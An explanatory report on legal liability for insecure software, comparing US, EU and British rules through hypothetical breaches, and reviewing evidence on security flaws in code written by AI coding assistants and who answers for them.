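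Cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act came to more than $52 million in fiscal year 2025, triple the previous year's total, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Some cases under the Act concern a contractor's failure to follow security rules rather than the sale of an insecure product. In September 2026 Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 because a business unit had allegedly failed to follow the security rules in a defence contract, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act Risk*. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act Liability* describes a similar settlement with the contractor LOGZONE that June. A private hospital that buys insecure software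 can't use the Act to recover its own losses.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against vendors of badly secured products. In 2016 it settled with the router maker ASUS after hackers accessed more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. ASUS had to run a security programme and accept independent audits for 20 years, but paid nothing. D-Link, another router maker, accepted a similar order in 2019 and also paid nothing. A judge had earlier rejected the FTC's claim that D-Link's practices were unfair, because the agency hadn't identified any customers who had suffered actual harm.

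The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting money back for customers. Other vendors can still use FTC orders as a guide to what the agency expects. Musser cites a review of 47 FTC cases that suggests the agency has asked for a fairly consistent minimum of security, although its authority to regulate security remains in doubt.

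### Federal policy since 2020

Congress could change most of these rules by passing a law. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to plan a national cyber strategy, drafted one that would make a vendor pay for harm from a flaw if it had not released a patch within 90 days of learning about the flaw. Victims could recover financial losses above $75,000, capped at 15 percent of the vendor's annual revenue.

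This law would not have helped either hospital, because Norfield released its patch after 63 days. The cap also protects vendors less than it seems to, because it appears to apply to each lawsuit separately. Musser calculates that if all 425 SolarWinds customers among the 500 largest American companies had sued over one flaw, the caps would have totaled almost 64 times SolarWinds' annual revenue.

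The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for legislation to make vendors liable for insecure software. It argued that vendors with market power should not be able to disclaim all liability by contract. The proposal would have exempted volunteers who write open-source code and offered a safe harbour to vendors that develop software securely. Congress did not pass such a law.

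Under a 2021 executive order, the administration also required the government's software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. A false attestation could lead to a False Claims Act case. President Biden added stricter requirements just before leaving office in January 2025.

President Trump revoked much of that last order in June 2025, criticising "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect the attestations, leaving each agency to choose its own approach. This probably weakens the False Claims Act as a tool against insecure software, because vendors that sign fewer statements are less likely to make a false one. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promised lighter and more consistent regulation, and didn't repeat the 2023 call for a vendor liability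 law.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would impose liability on a narrower group. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The bill wouldn't help Alder, because Norfield's program isn't an AI system, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Who should be able to sue?

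Musser agrees that vendors should pay more often, but thinks most reformers wrongly describe what vendors owe and to whom. These reformers' proposals generally make a vendor liable when an attacker exploits a vulnerability, but not when another kind of bug causes the same harm.

He compares the CrowdStrike outage with NotPetya, a 2017 attack that also caused about $10 billion in losses. Russian-backed hackers had put malware into accounting software made by a small Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. Linkos almost certainly couldn't have stopped them, while CrowdStrike seems to have skipped basic tests. Yet under most proposals, Linkos might have to pay and CrowdStrike would not.

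The distinction is also hard to apply, because programmers often can't tell whether a bug is a vulnerability until somebody finds a way to exploit it. It is even harder to apply to AI products. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car mistake it for a speed limit sign, but whoever put the tape there didn't break through any security barrier. It is unclear whether the car has a vulnerability or is just bad at recognizing signs.

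Musser also objects that reformers want to give vendors the unusual duty to protect customers from criminals before the ordinary duty not to harm customers carelessly themselves. A landlord who must protect tenants from burglars is already liable for carelessly injuring them, but under the reformers' proposals, a vendor would still not be liable for harm its own bugs cause directly.

That could lead to bad decisions about patches. Suppose Norfield had reached day 88 under the commission's 90-day rule and hadn't finished testing its patch. If it waited, it might owe millions to a hospital that attackers robbed on day 91, but it would owe nothing if it released the patch and crashed every hospital's servers. Musser thinks national security officials, who have led the campaign for liability, may accept this tradeoff more readily than customers would.

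Musser instead proposes treating software development like medicine or law. Clients can sue a professional for careless work even when they have lost only money, because they can't judge the work themselves and the professional can't promise a perfect result. Software buyers are in much the same position, since they usually can't see the code. Under his rule, buyers could sue over any careless flaw, whether or not a hacker was involved, and the vendor couldn't use its licence to disclaim all responsibility.

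In return, only customers and a few people close to the contract could sue. Because one flaw can harm millions of people on the same day, Musser would rather limit who can sue than which mistakes make a vendor liable. This limit would also protect volunteers who give their code away, because they have no customers.

Alder would benefit because, as the buyer, it would only have to prove that Norfield had been careless. Alder's patients could not sue Norfield over their stolen records. Musser replies that a data breach costs the business that suffers it much more than it costs any one person, so the business's claim is enough to make vendors careful. But he concedes that this may not hold when many people combine their claims, as they did over MOVEit. The judge in that case has let negligence claims proceed against the vendor, so Musser's rule could take away claims that some victims now have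 if it replaced state law.

Musser admits to other difficulties. Programmers need no licence, their work varies enormously, and malpractice law usually holds individuals responsible rather than companies. A vendor with millions of customers could still go bankrupt after one mistake.

Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, two law professors who favour product liability, would object that Musser's approach lets vendors off too easily, because a vendor could follow every customary procedure and still sell something dangerous. Musser answers that juries can find a whole profession's customs unreasonable, although he expects this to be rare.

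The best reply to Musser is that security flaws differ from other bugs in ways that matter for liability. Customers notice when a program keeps crashing and can buy another one. They can't see a missing security check, and when an attacker exploits it, much of the harm may fall on people who never chose the program. Musser acknowledges that thefts of confidential data come mostly from vulnerabilities and might in theory justify special treatment.

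This reply supports letting outsiders like Alder's patients sue when someone steals their data, but it doesn't justify excusing CrowdStrike. A hospital loses as much when an untested update closes it for nine days as when a hacker does, and Congress could let customers sue in both cases. Congress could also make vendors liable for careless security patches, which would remove most of the incentive to rush them.

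## How does European law hold software makers responsible?

European legislators have already made some of the choices that Congress has avoided. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a private person can claim compensation from the maker of insecure software without proving carelessness, even if a criminal caused the damage. A company that loses money through the same flaw cannot claim under the Directive, which covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and connected devices, and authorities enforce them with fines.

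(A directive takes effect through national laws that each member state must pass. The Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation, so it applies directly.)

### When is software defective?

American courts still disagree about whether software sold on its own is a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this in Europe by including software in its definition of a product. According to its preamble, this applies to cloud services and subscriptions too, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that designs a product to keep learning remains responsible if the product learns harmful behavior. The Directive does not count information as a product, so nobody can use it to sue over a mistake in an e-book or over bare source code.

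A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety, and the preamble confirms that a vulnerability can make a product defective. But not every vulnerability necessarily does, and a court might excuse an obscure mistake that only a very skilled attacker could exploit. Norfield's missing check on file names would be hard to excuse, because programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades.

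Under the Directive, a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so Norfield could still release a patch without conceding the case. Without that rule, a vendor might hesitate to publish a fix that claimants could use against it.

Under the 1985 directive that this one replaces, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary security update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates. The Directive does not require it to do so, but a vendor that leaves a dangerous flaw unpatched may have to pay for the harm. It is unclear whether a vendor can end its control by announcing the end of support, since it could often still send an update.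 Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If Norfield builds a volunteer's free code into a product and the code is defective, Norfield is liable, not the volunteer. The exemption ends when somebody charges for the software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data that they use for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Some cases in between are uncertain. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian developer about to release a first app doubts that a free tool on a company's website would be exempt, but isn't sure.

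Claimants also need somebody they can reach, so if the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, failing those, a company that stores and delivers the product. A shop or other distributor becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules work better for physical products than for downloads, because someone who gets a program directly from an American vendor's website may find that nobody in the EU imported, stored or delivered it.

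### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be hard for someone whose only evidence is an empty hard drive, so the European Parliament and Council eased the burden of proof in several ways.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the vendor disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. But the vendor may have to compile new documents that explain its technical records. This is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where litigants routinely have to hand over internal files. The law firm Reed Smith notes in its *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules. The firm also points out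 that messages to in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. A claimant could therefore obtain an AI developer's letter reporting a flaw and whatever the vendor's staff wrote about it afterwards.

The court presumes that a product was defective if the vendor fails to make a required disclosure, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

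Even after disclosure, a case may be so technical that the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or link is *likely* for the court to presume it. According to the preamble, a claimant in a case about an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

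Under European law, Norfield's licence can't exclude or cap what it owes an injured person, and Norfield can't reduce its liability because an attacker contributed to the harm. The European Parliament and Council gave a hacker exploiting a vulnerability as their example of such an attacker. In an American court, the licence terms and the attacker's role would both help Norfield. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce or eliminate compensation in Europe, for example if they negligently ignored an available update.

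Norfield could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. It would have to show that the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere was not enough to reveal it while the product was under Norfield's control, regardless of what the company's own staff knew. The defence was designed for problems such as unknown side effects, and it does not suit software well because most security flaws are new examples of familiar mistakes. A vendor might have a better chance if attackers used a completely new technique, but if it could still send updates, that advantage would last only until somebody published the technique.

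### One flaw, two victims

Suppose Norfield also makes a storage box for homes and small offices, and its software lacks the same check. In January 2027 Lena, a teacher in Hamburg, buys a newly made box for her family photographs. A furniture dealer in the same city, a limited company, buys another for its orders and invoices. In March, attackers use the flaw to take over both boxes, copy the files and delete them. They also damage a laptop connected to each box so badly that it no longer starts. Norfield has not released a patch.

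| Loss | Lena | The furniture dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering deleted files | €1,400, covered | €8,000, not covered |
| The ruined laptop | €900, covered | €900, not covered |
| The storage box itself | €300, not covered | €300, not covered |
| A week's lost trade | None | €60,000, not covered |
| **Compensation under the Directive** | **€2,300** | **€0** |

Both victims can point to the same defect, and the attackers' crime doesn't excuse Norfield. But the Directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover financial loss on its own, or damage to property used exclusively for work.

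Lena's claim could be smaller if she mixed work and private use. Her laptop would still be covered if she also marked homework on it, but any files she used even partly for work would not be. The legislators excluded those files because they feared too many lawsuits. She would also recover nothing for files she could restore from a free backup, since she would have lost no money. Whether she can claim for distress over lost photographs depends on national law.

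The Directive doesn't cover privacy violations by themselves, so Lena gets nothing more if the attackers' copies of her photographs appear online. EU data protection law gives people a right to compensation for such violations, but mainly against organisations that handle their data. If Alder Hospital were in Europe, its patients would usually have to claim against Alder for their stolen records. A patient injured in the attack could claim against Norfield under the Directive, and an insurer that had paid for the treatment could take over that part of the claim.

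As a natural person, a self-employed designer can claim all the resulting material losses if attackers destroy a laptop she uses for both work and watching films. Those losses might include a week's fees, but a court would have to separate the fees from the loss of her work files, which the Product Liability Directive excludes.

The Directive doesn't help the furniture dealer, which would have to rely on contract or negligence law. If it bought the box directly from Norfield under German law, it could claim for breach of contract, and German courts restrict how far a vendor's standard terms can exclude liability, even between businesses. If it bought the box from a shop, its contract is with the shop, which normally isn't to blame for a manufacturer's mistake. German courts have sometimes treated deleting stored data as damage to property, which might support a negligence claim against Norfield.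 The dealer may have a better chance than Alder would in many American states.

### Security rules and fines

The security rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) apply no matter who buys the product, so they are meant to protect businesses like the furniture dealer as well as people like Lena. The Act covers software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. It exempts some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. It also covers a cloud service if a product needs it to work and the manufacturer is responsible for it, but a service that people use through a browser generally falls under other law.

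Manufacturers must assess a product's risks and design it accordingly. They must sell it with secure default settings, protect it against unauthorised access, protect its data and limit the ways an attacker could get in. They may not put a product on the market with a known exploitable vulnerability. Norfield knew about its missing check for 63 days before it published a patch, so under this last rule it would apparently have had to stop selling the program in the meantime or find another way to block the attack.

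Manufacturers must also keep a list of the software components in each product, accept reports of flaws, fix flaws without delay and supply security updates free of charge. If they find a flaw in a component, including a free one, they must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix they have written. This could help overstretched volunteer maintainers.

Hannes Snellman's *About the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) (Proposal)*, a law firm's summary, puts the support period at five years or more, unless people are likely to use the product for less than five years. If users can reasonably expect to use it for longer, the manufacturer must support it for longer. A router or an industrial machine may therefore need support for a decade.

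Volunteers who publish free software without making money from it have no duties. Foundations that support free software intended for commercial use are "open-source software stewards", a new legal category with lighter duties. They must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but authorities can't fine them.

Breaking the security requirements or a manufacturer's main duties carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. The limit is €10 million or 2 percent for most other breaches, and €5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities misleading information. Authorities can also order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a product, which may worry it more than a fine. Most manufacturers check their own products, and outside assessment is compulsory only for certain sensitive kinds, such as firewalls.

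The Cyber Resilience Act takes effect in three stages, according to EU Monitor's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The rules on the bodies that assess products apply from 11 June 2026, and the duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents applies from 11 September 2026. The security requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then are exempt from them unless someone substantially modifies the products.

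The timing matters to claimants because a breach of these requirements can help them under the Directive. Suppose Lena buys a new storage box in January 2028 instead. She shows, perhaps with an authority's decision, that the box did not comply with the rule on protecting stored data. If the court agrees that the rule exists to prevent damage like hers, it presumes that the box was defective. Deleted files are typical of such a defect, so the court also presumes that the defect caused her loss. Norfield then has to prove otherwise, for example by showing that the attackers had guessed her password.

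Not every breach would help Lena. If Norfield sent a late report to the authorities, that would be weak evidence that the box was unsafe when she bought it. Full compliance would not protect Norfield either, because a product can meet every written requirement and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Lena's real box, from January 2027, is too early for this argument, but she may have another argument if the box uses Wi-Fi. Since August 2025, separate EU rules have required many internet-connected radio devices to protect personal data, and failure to comply with those rules might support the same presumption.

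### Twenty-seven national laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Januschewsky reported that, as of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry's draft and no government bill before parliament.

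A claimant can lose a case because a country is late in putting the Directive into national law. In general, a person can't rely directly on a directive against a private company. If Lena lived in Vienna and Austria had not yet passed its new law, she would have to sue under the country's 1988 act, and it was disputed whether software was a product under that act. The judge would have to read the act in line with the Directive as far as its wording allowed. Lena might also be able to sue the Austrian state for the delay, but that would be a lot of effort to recover €2,300.

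National laws must be equally strict except where the Directive lets them differ. For example, countries can decide whether manufacturers are liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland will keep its rule that they are, while Germany will let makers of most products, including software, argue in their defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that might let claimants benefit from the presumptions more easily, but it is doubtful whether the Directive permits that. The law firm Faegre Drinker warns in *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) that such differences may lead claimants to look for the most favourable court.

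### The AI liability directive that never passed

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, for fault-based claims over harm caused by AI systems. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a careless act had caused an AI system's harmful output. It would not have created strict liability, but it could have helped with claims for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination or a company's financial loss, where national law allowed them.

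The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and did so later that year. Its official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between governments and Parliament. Several governments and industry groups had argued that the proposal was unnecessary once the EU had both the AI Act and new product liability rules. The Commission was also trying to cut regulation, and the Trump administration was openly criticising European technology law. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on the proposal, said the withdrawal would mainly benefit large technology companies.

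The argument that the proposal was unnecessary is sound for Lena, who doesn't need to prove fault, but weak for the furniture dealer. If an AI agent had deleted the dealer's orders, the dealer would have to prove carelessness under ordinary national law, without the help the proposal would have given. No one appears to have put forward a replacement.

### Great Britain keeps the old rules

The United Kingdom left the EU before the new Directive existed, and Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old Directive. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity. A storage box is clearly goods, but a downloaded program may not be, and deleted photographs probably don't count as damaged property. If Lena lived in Leeds, she might be compensated for her laptop but not for her files.

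She might also have a claim under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 if a trader supplied her with digital content that damaged her device or her other files. But she would have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the damage, and she could claim only against that trader.

Britain introduced broad security rules for consumer gadgets before the EU did. Since April 2024, manufacturers of connected consumer devices may not use default passwords that are easy to guess or shared between devices. They must provide a contact for reports of flaws and say how long they will supply security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue. But the law sets no minimum update period, and it doesn't cover software sold on its own. Britain has only a voluntary code of practice for such software, introduced in May 2025.

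A British furniture dealer might have a fairly good claim against a software vendor, because courts can reject unreasonable limits on liability in the vendor's standard terms. In 1996 the Court of Appeal refused to let the computer company ICL rely on a £100,000 cap after its software overcounted a district's taxpayers, which led the local council to set its tax too low. The council was ICL's customer, but a business with no contract with the vendor would struggle to recover purely financial losses.

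Unlike Great Britain, Northern Ireland must adopt the new Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so Lena would be better off in Belfast than in Leeds. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has begun to review whether the 1987 act suits software and AI.

### Objections from both sides

German industry strongly opposed the national law implementing the Directive. The industry federation BDI (2026) argued that easier proof for claimants and the end of liability limits tilt a balanced system against manufacturers and invite abusive lawsuits. Germany's old law capped a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from one defect at €85 million, which the Directive doesn't allow. BDI wants courts to read the new rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets better. The chambers of commerce also expect more lawsuits (DIHK, *Product liability extended*).

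Abuse seems less likely than BDI suggests, because claimants must make a plausible case before seeing any documents and can recover only for the kinds of damage on the list. Few people will go to court over €2,300. The total size of the claims is a more serious concern. If attackers wipe a million storage boxes in one night, a million small claims add up to more than most vendors could pay, and consumer organisations can bring many claims together. Insurers can't easily spread that risk, because all the claims arrive at once.

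The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), from Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, drew attention to costs for makers of components. The Directive partly addresses this by letting a manufacturer agree not to recover damages from a small software company whose code it uses. The injured person can still sue either company, so the agreement protects the software company only as far as the manufacturer can pay. Januschewsky thinks the new liability will matter more to small software businesses than the AI Act does.

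The European consumer organisation BEUC counts the Directive among its successes in *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*. But consumer groups had wanted manufacturers to bear the burden of proof from the start, and the defence for undiscoverable defects to be abolished. Legislators refused to shift the burden fully because manufacturers are already liable even when they are not at fault. That is reasonable if courts readily order disclosure and apply presumptions that help claimants. Otherwise, someone like Lena would have to pay an expert more than it cost to recover her photographs.

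There is no evidence yet that either law has made software safer or driven vendors out of the market. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) points out that the first judgments are some way off because the rules apply only to new products. Courts will have to decide which software errors justify compensation, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the Commission must report by December 2030 on the Directive's costs and benefits and on whether manufacturers can still buy insurance.

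## Who is responsible for flaws in code written by AI?

An AI coding assistant wrote Norfield's upload page without the check on file names, and one of Norfield's programmers accepted it. Norfield is responsible for that program in both Europe and the United States, much as if the programmer had written every line. It is less clear whether the company that supplied the assistant should also pay. That depends partly on how often coding tools leave out security checks, and on whether programmers would do better without them.

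### The first tests of coding assistants

GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggests the next lines of code while a programmer types. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave it 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where a careless continuation would create a known kind of flaw. About 40 percent of Copilot's completions were vulnerable. In one part of the test, its top suggestion was vulnerable for 24 of 54 programs. No programmers did the same exercises, so the test couldn't show whether Copilot was worse than a person.

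*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated 29 of these exercises with a later version of Copilot. The share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5 to 27.3 percent, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). Because the exercises were nearly the same, the drop is decent evidence that the tool had improved.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. But in an experiment on writing C code, Sandoval and colleagues found that assistant users produced only 10 percent more security bugs than the control group.

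A more recent experiment suggests that programmers' own code is a low standard for security. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports on 44 professional developers who completed tasks with and without Copilot, using security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption. Copilot helped them write code that worked, especially on harder tasks. None of them wrote a fully secure program with or without it, although they knew that the researchers would evaluate security.

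### What coding agents do in 2026

Unlike Copilot in 2021, coding agents can write whole programs, run them and correct their own mistakes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 450 tasks based on 150 real flaws.

For each flaw, the researchers removed the code that contained it and asked the agent to write a replacement. The missing part could be a function, a file or a large section of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and replayed an attack against it.

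The agents wrote working code in 74 to 91 percent of tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25 percent. A programmer who accepted code because it worked would usually have shipped a security flaw.

The agents did best with checks that careful code includes anyway, such as making sure that data fits in the memory set aside for it. In these cases, 34 percent of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. Flaws in handling files and folders, like Norfield's, came next at 24 percent. The agents almost never succeeded when the defence was a policy that nobody had stated, with under 1 percent succeeding on flaws that reveal information to the wrong person.

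These results don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases where a serious flaw was possible, and most code isn't like that. They also had no human comparison group. People had presumably written most of the original code, and every task came from a project in which somebody had already made the mistake. (Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose own model helped to write the tests and finished in the middle of the field.)

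The researchers reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, and this helped most of them.

| Agent | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
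| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

With the reminder, the first three agents succeeded in about half of the file-handling tasks. If Norfield's programmer had added such a sentence in March, the assistant would have been more likely to include the check. The reminder did little for unstated policies, since an agent can't tell which records to withhold if it doesn't know which are private.

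*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports much better scores for Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 5.5, on 48 tasks. The code it wrote was both working and secure 86.7 percent of the time. Asking it for secure code raised this only to 87.9 percent, because the code became more secure but worked less often. A system that had the model evaluate its own code reached 93.3 percent.

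The gap between 25 and 87 percent is probably due more to differences between the tasks than between the models. Researchers also keep writing new tests, which makes it hard to tell how much newer models have improved. Copilot clearly improved on the old exercises, but the best agents of 2026 still fail most of the hard ones.

A second model could catch some of what the first one misses. The best of the six agents solved 25 percent of the tasks that Wu and colleagues set, while 44 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one agent. But the researchers didn't test one agent reviewing another's work, and no agent solved the remaining 56 percent.

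### Flaws that reached real software

Laboratory tests can't show how many flaws survive review and reach users. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) came closer to measuring this by checking Copilot code that programmers had used in real projects. Copilot's chat version could fix some of the weaknesses.

Georgia Tech researchers now count published flaws that they can trace to an AI tool. According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, they start with the fix for a flaw, work back to the change that introduced it, and look for signs of an AI coding tool in the project's history. Language models then check whether the AI-written change caused the flaw. The lab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 such flaws between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, including 43 of critical or high severity.

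The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Programmers may have used agents more, or researchers may have found more flaws of every kind, and either could raise the count without AI code getting any worse.

The total is also far too low. Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, a project that AI appears to have largely written. It has more than 300 security advisories, but the team could confirm AI's part in only about 20 because most of the traces were gone. Zhao estimated that the real number of AI-linked flaws was 5 to 10 times the number detected, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. The team can't assume that people wrote the flawed code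 behind the rest of the 46,831 advisories it scanned, so 78 out of 46,831 isn't evidence that AI causes few flaws.

Some AI tools make the same mistake in many applications. Lovable builds complete web applications from plain-language descriptions. A May 2025 study of 1,645 of these applications found that 170 let anyone see personal information, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. In about 70 percent of Lovable's applications, the database setting that controls which records each user can see was switched off.

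Surveys by security companies are weaker evidence. In a Snyk survey, 56.4 percent of software professionals said that insecure AI suggestions were common, and in a Salt Security survey, nearly all security chiefs were worried about AI-generated code (Udinmwen, 2026, *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations*). Both companies sell products that address the problem, and neither survey measured how many flaws reached users.

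### Who answers for the upload page?

The evidence suggests that Norfield's assistant made an ordinary mistake and that its programmer made another by not noticing it. Alder Hospital, which lost $15 million after the July break-in, could blame several parties.

| Party | Part in the break-in | Likely position in an American court today |
|---|---|---|
| Norfield | Shipped the page and took 63 days to patch it | The obvious defendant, though its licence and the economic loss rule may defeat most of the claim |
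| Its programmer | Accepted the page without the check | The employer normally answers for mistakes at work |
| The toolmaker | Supplied the assistant | Contract terms limit Norfield's claim; Alder's faces doubts over duty and product status |
| Alder | Ran the program before a patch existed | Bears most of its own loss and may owe its patients |
| A volunteer maintainer | May have written code that the assistant imitated | Almost certainly owes nothing |

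Norfield can't avoid responsibility by blaming the assistant. In *Vibe coding, Real liability*, the law firm McDonald Hopkins thinks AI authorship is unlikely to be a meaningful defence, because courts and regulators look at the organisation's own security. Norfield chose the tool, decided how much to review and released the result. If the programmer had worked for an outside contractor, Norfield might recover some of its costs from that contractor, depending on their contract.

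The toolmaker is the company that supplies the coding tool. It may be an AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or a smaller company that builds its tool on a developer's model. In the second case, either company could be responsible for a flaw, and the contract between them also matters. If the generated code lacks a security check, the cause could be how the developer trained the model or what instructions the smaller company gave it.

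An operator can also become its own vendor. If a department at Birch Hospital uses an agent to build an appointment page, there is no separate vendor like Norfield between the hospital and the toolmaker, and the hospital would still have to answer to its patients. Ami Luttwak of the security firm Wiz warns in Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026) that mistakes are even more likely when people who aren't developers build applications.

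Security experts who examined failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. Claude Fable 5 copied word for word more often than any other agent. Norfield's upload page might therefore contain code copied from a free program whose maintainer has never heard of Norfield. Open-source licences normally disclaim all warranties, and it is hard to see what duty the maintainer would have broken.

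This kind of copying also makes flaws harder to repair. If Norfield had installed the free program in the usual way, the program's name and version number would appear in Norfield's list of components, and an advisory could alert the company. Code that a model has reproduced from memory isn't listed this way, so Norfield might not learn of the flaw even if the maintainer fixed the original and announced the fix publicly.

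### What the toolmaker promises

If Alder wins money from Norfield, Norfield may try to recover it from the toolmaker. Whether it succeeds will depend mostly on their contract, which may include an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or losses. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Microsoft's promise included GitHub Copilot.

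Those promises addressed the worry that a model might reproduce someone's protected code or text. They don't help Norfield with a hospital's claim over a break-in. If the assistant had copied the upload page from a competitor's program, the promises might protect Norfield against the competitor's copyright suit but not against Alder's suit over the flaw in the same code. To shift the cost of the flaw, Norfield would need a separate promise about security.

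A coding tool is also software, so the usual licence terms can work against Norfield as they work against Alder. Suppose Norfield pays $24,000 a year for the assistant, and the contract caps the toolmaker's liability at one year's fees. Even if Norfield proved that the toolmaker broke the contract, it would recover less than 0.2 percent of Alder's loss.

The dispute might also never reach a public court. After a November 2025 breach at the analytics company Mixpanel, consumers and businesses sued both Mixpanel and OpenAI. OpenAI asked the judge to send the claims to individual arbitration under its terms of use, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. That case was not about AI-written code, but a coding tool's terms could contain a similar clause. If so, a private arbitrator could decide Norfield's claim, and other vendors with the same missing check might not learn about it. Alder never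 agreed to those terms, so they normally wouldn't bind it.

### Is a coding assistant a product?

Since Alder has no contract with the toolmaker, it might try a product liability claim. American courts have only begun to consider whether AI systems are products. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the chatbot application could be a product and let the claim proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

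George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and so did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. The mother's claims concerned the application's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Alder would need to describe its claim in a similar way, for example by saying that the assistant has no step that checks its code for security. If Alder instead said that the assistant wrote a bad line, that would sound more like a complaint about content, and a court might treat the line as advice that Norfield was free to reject.

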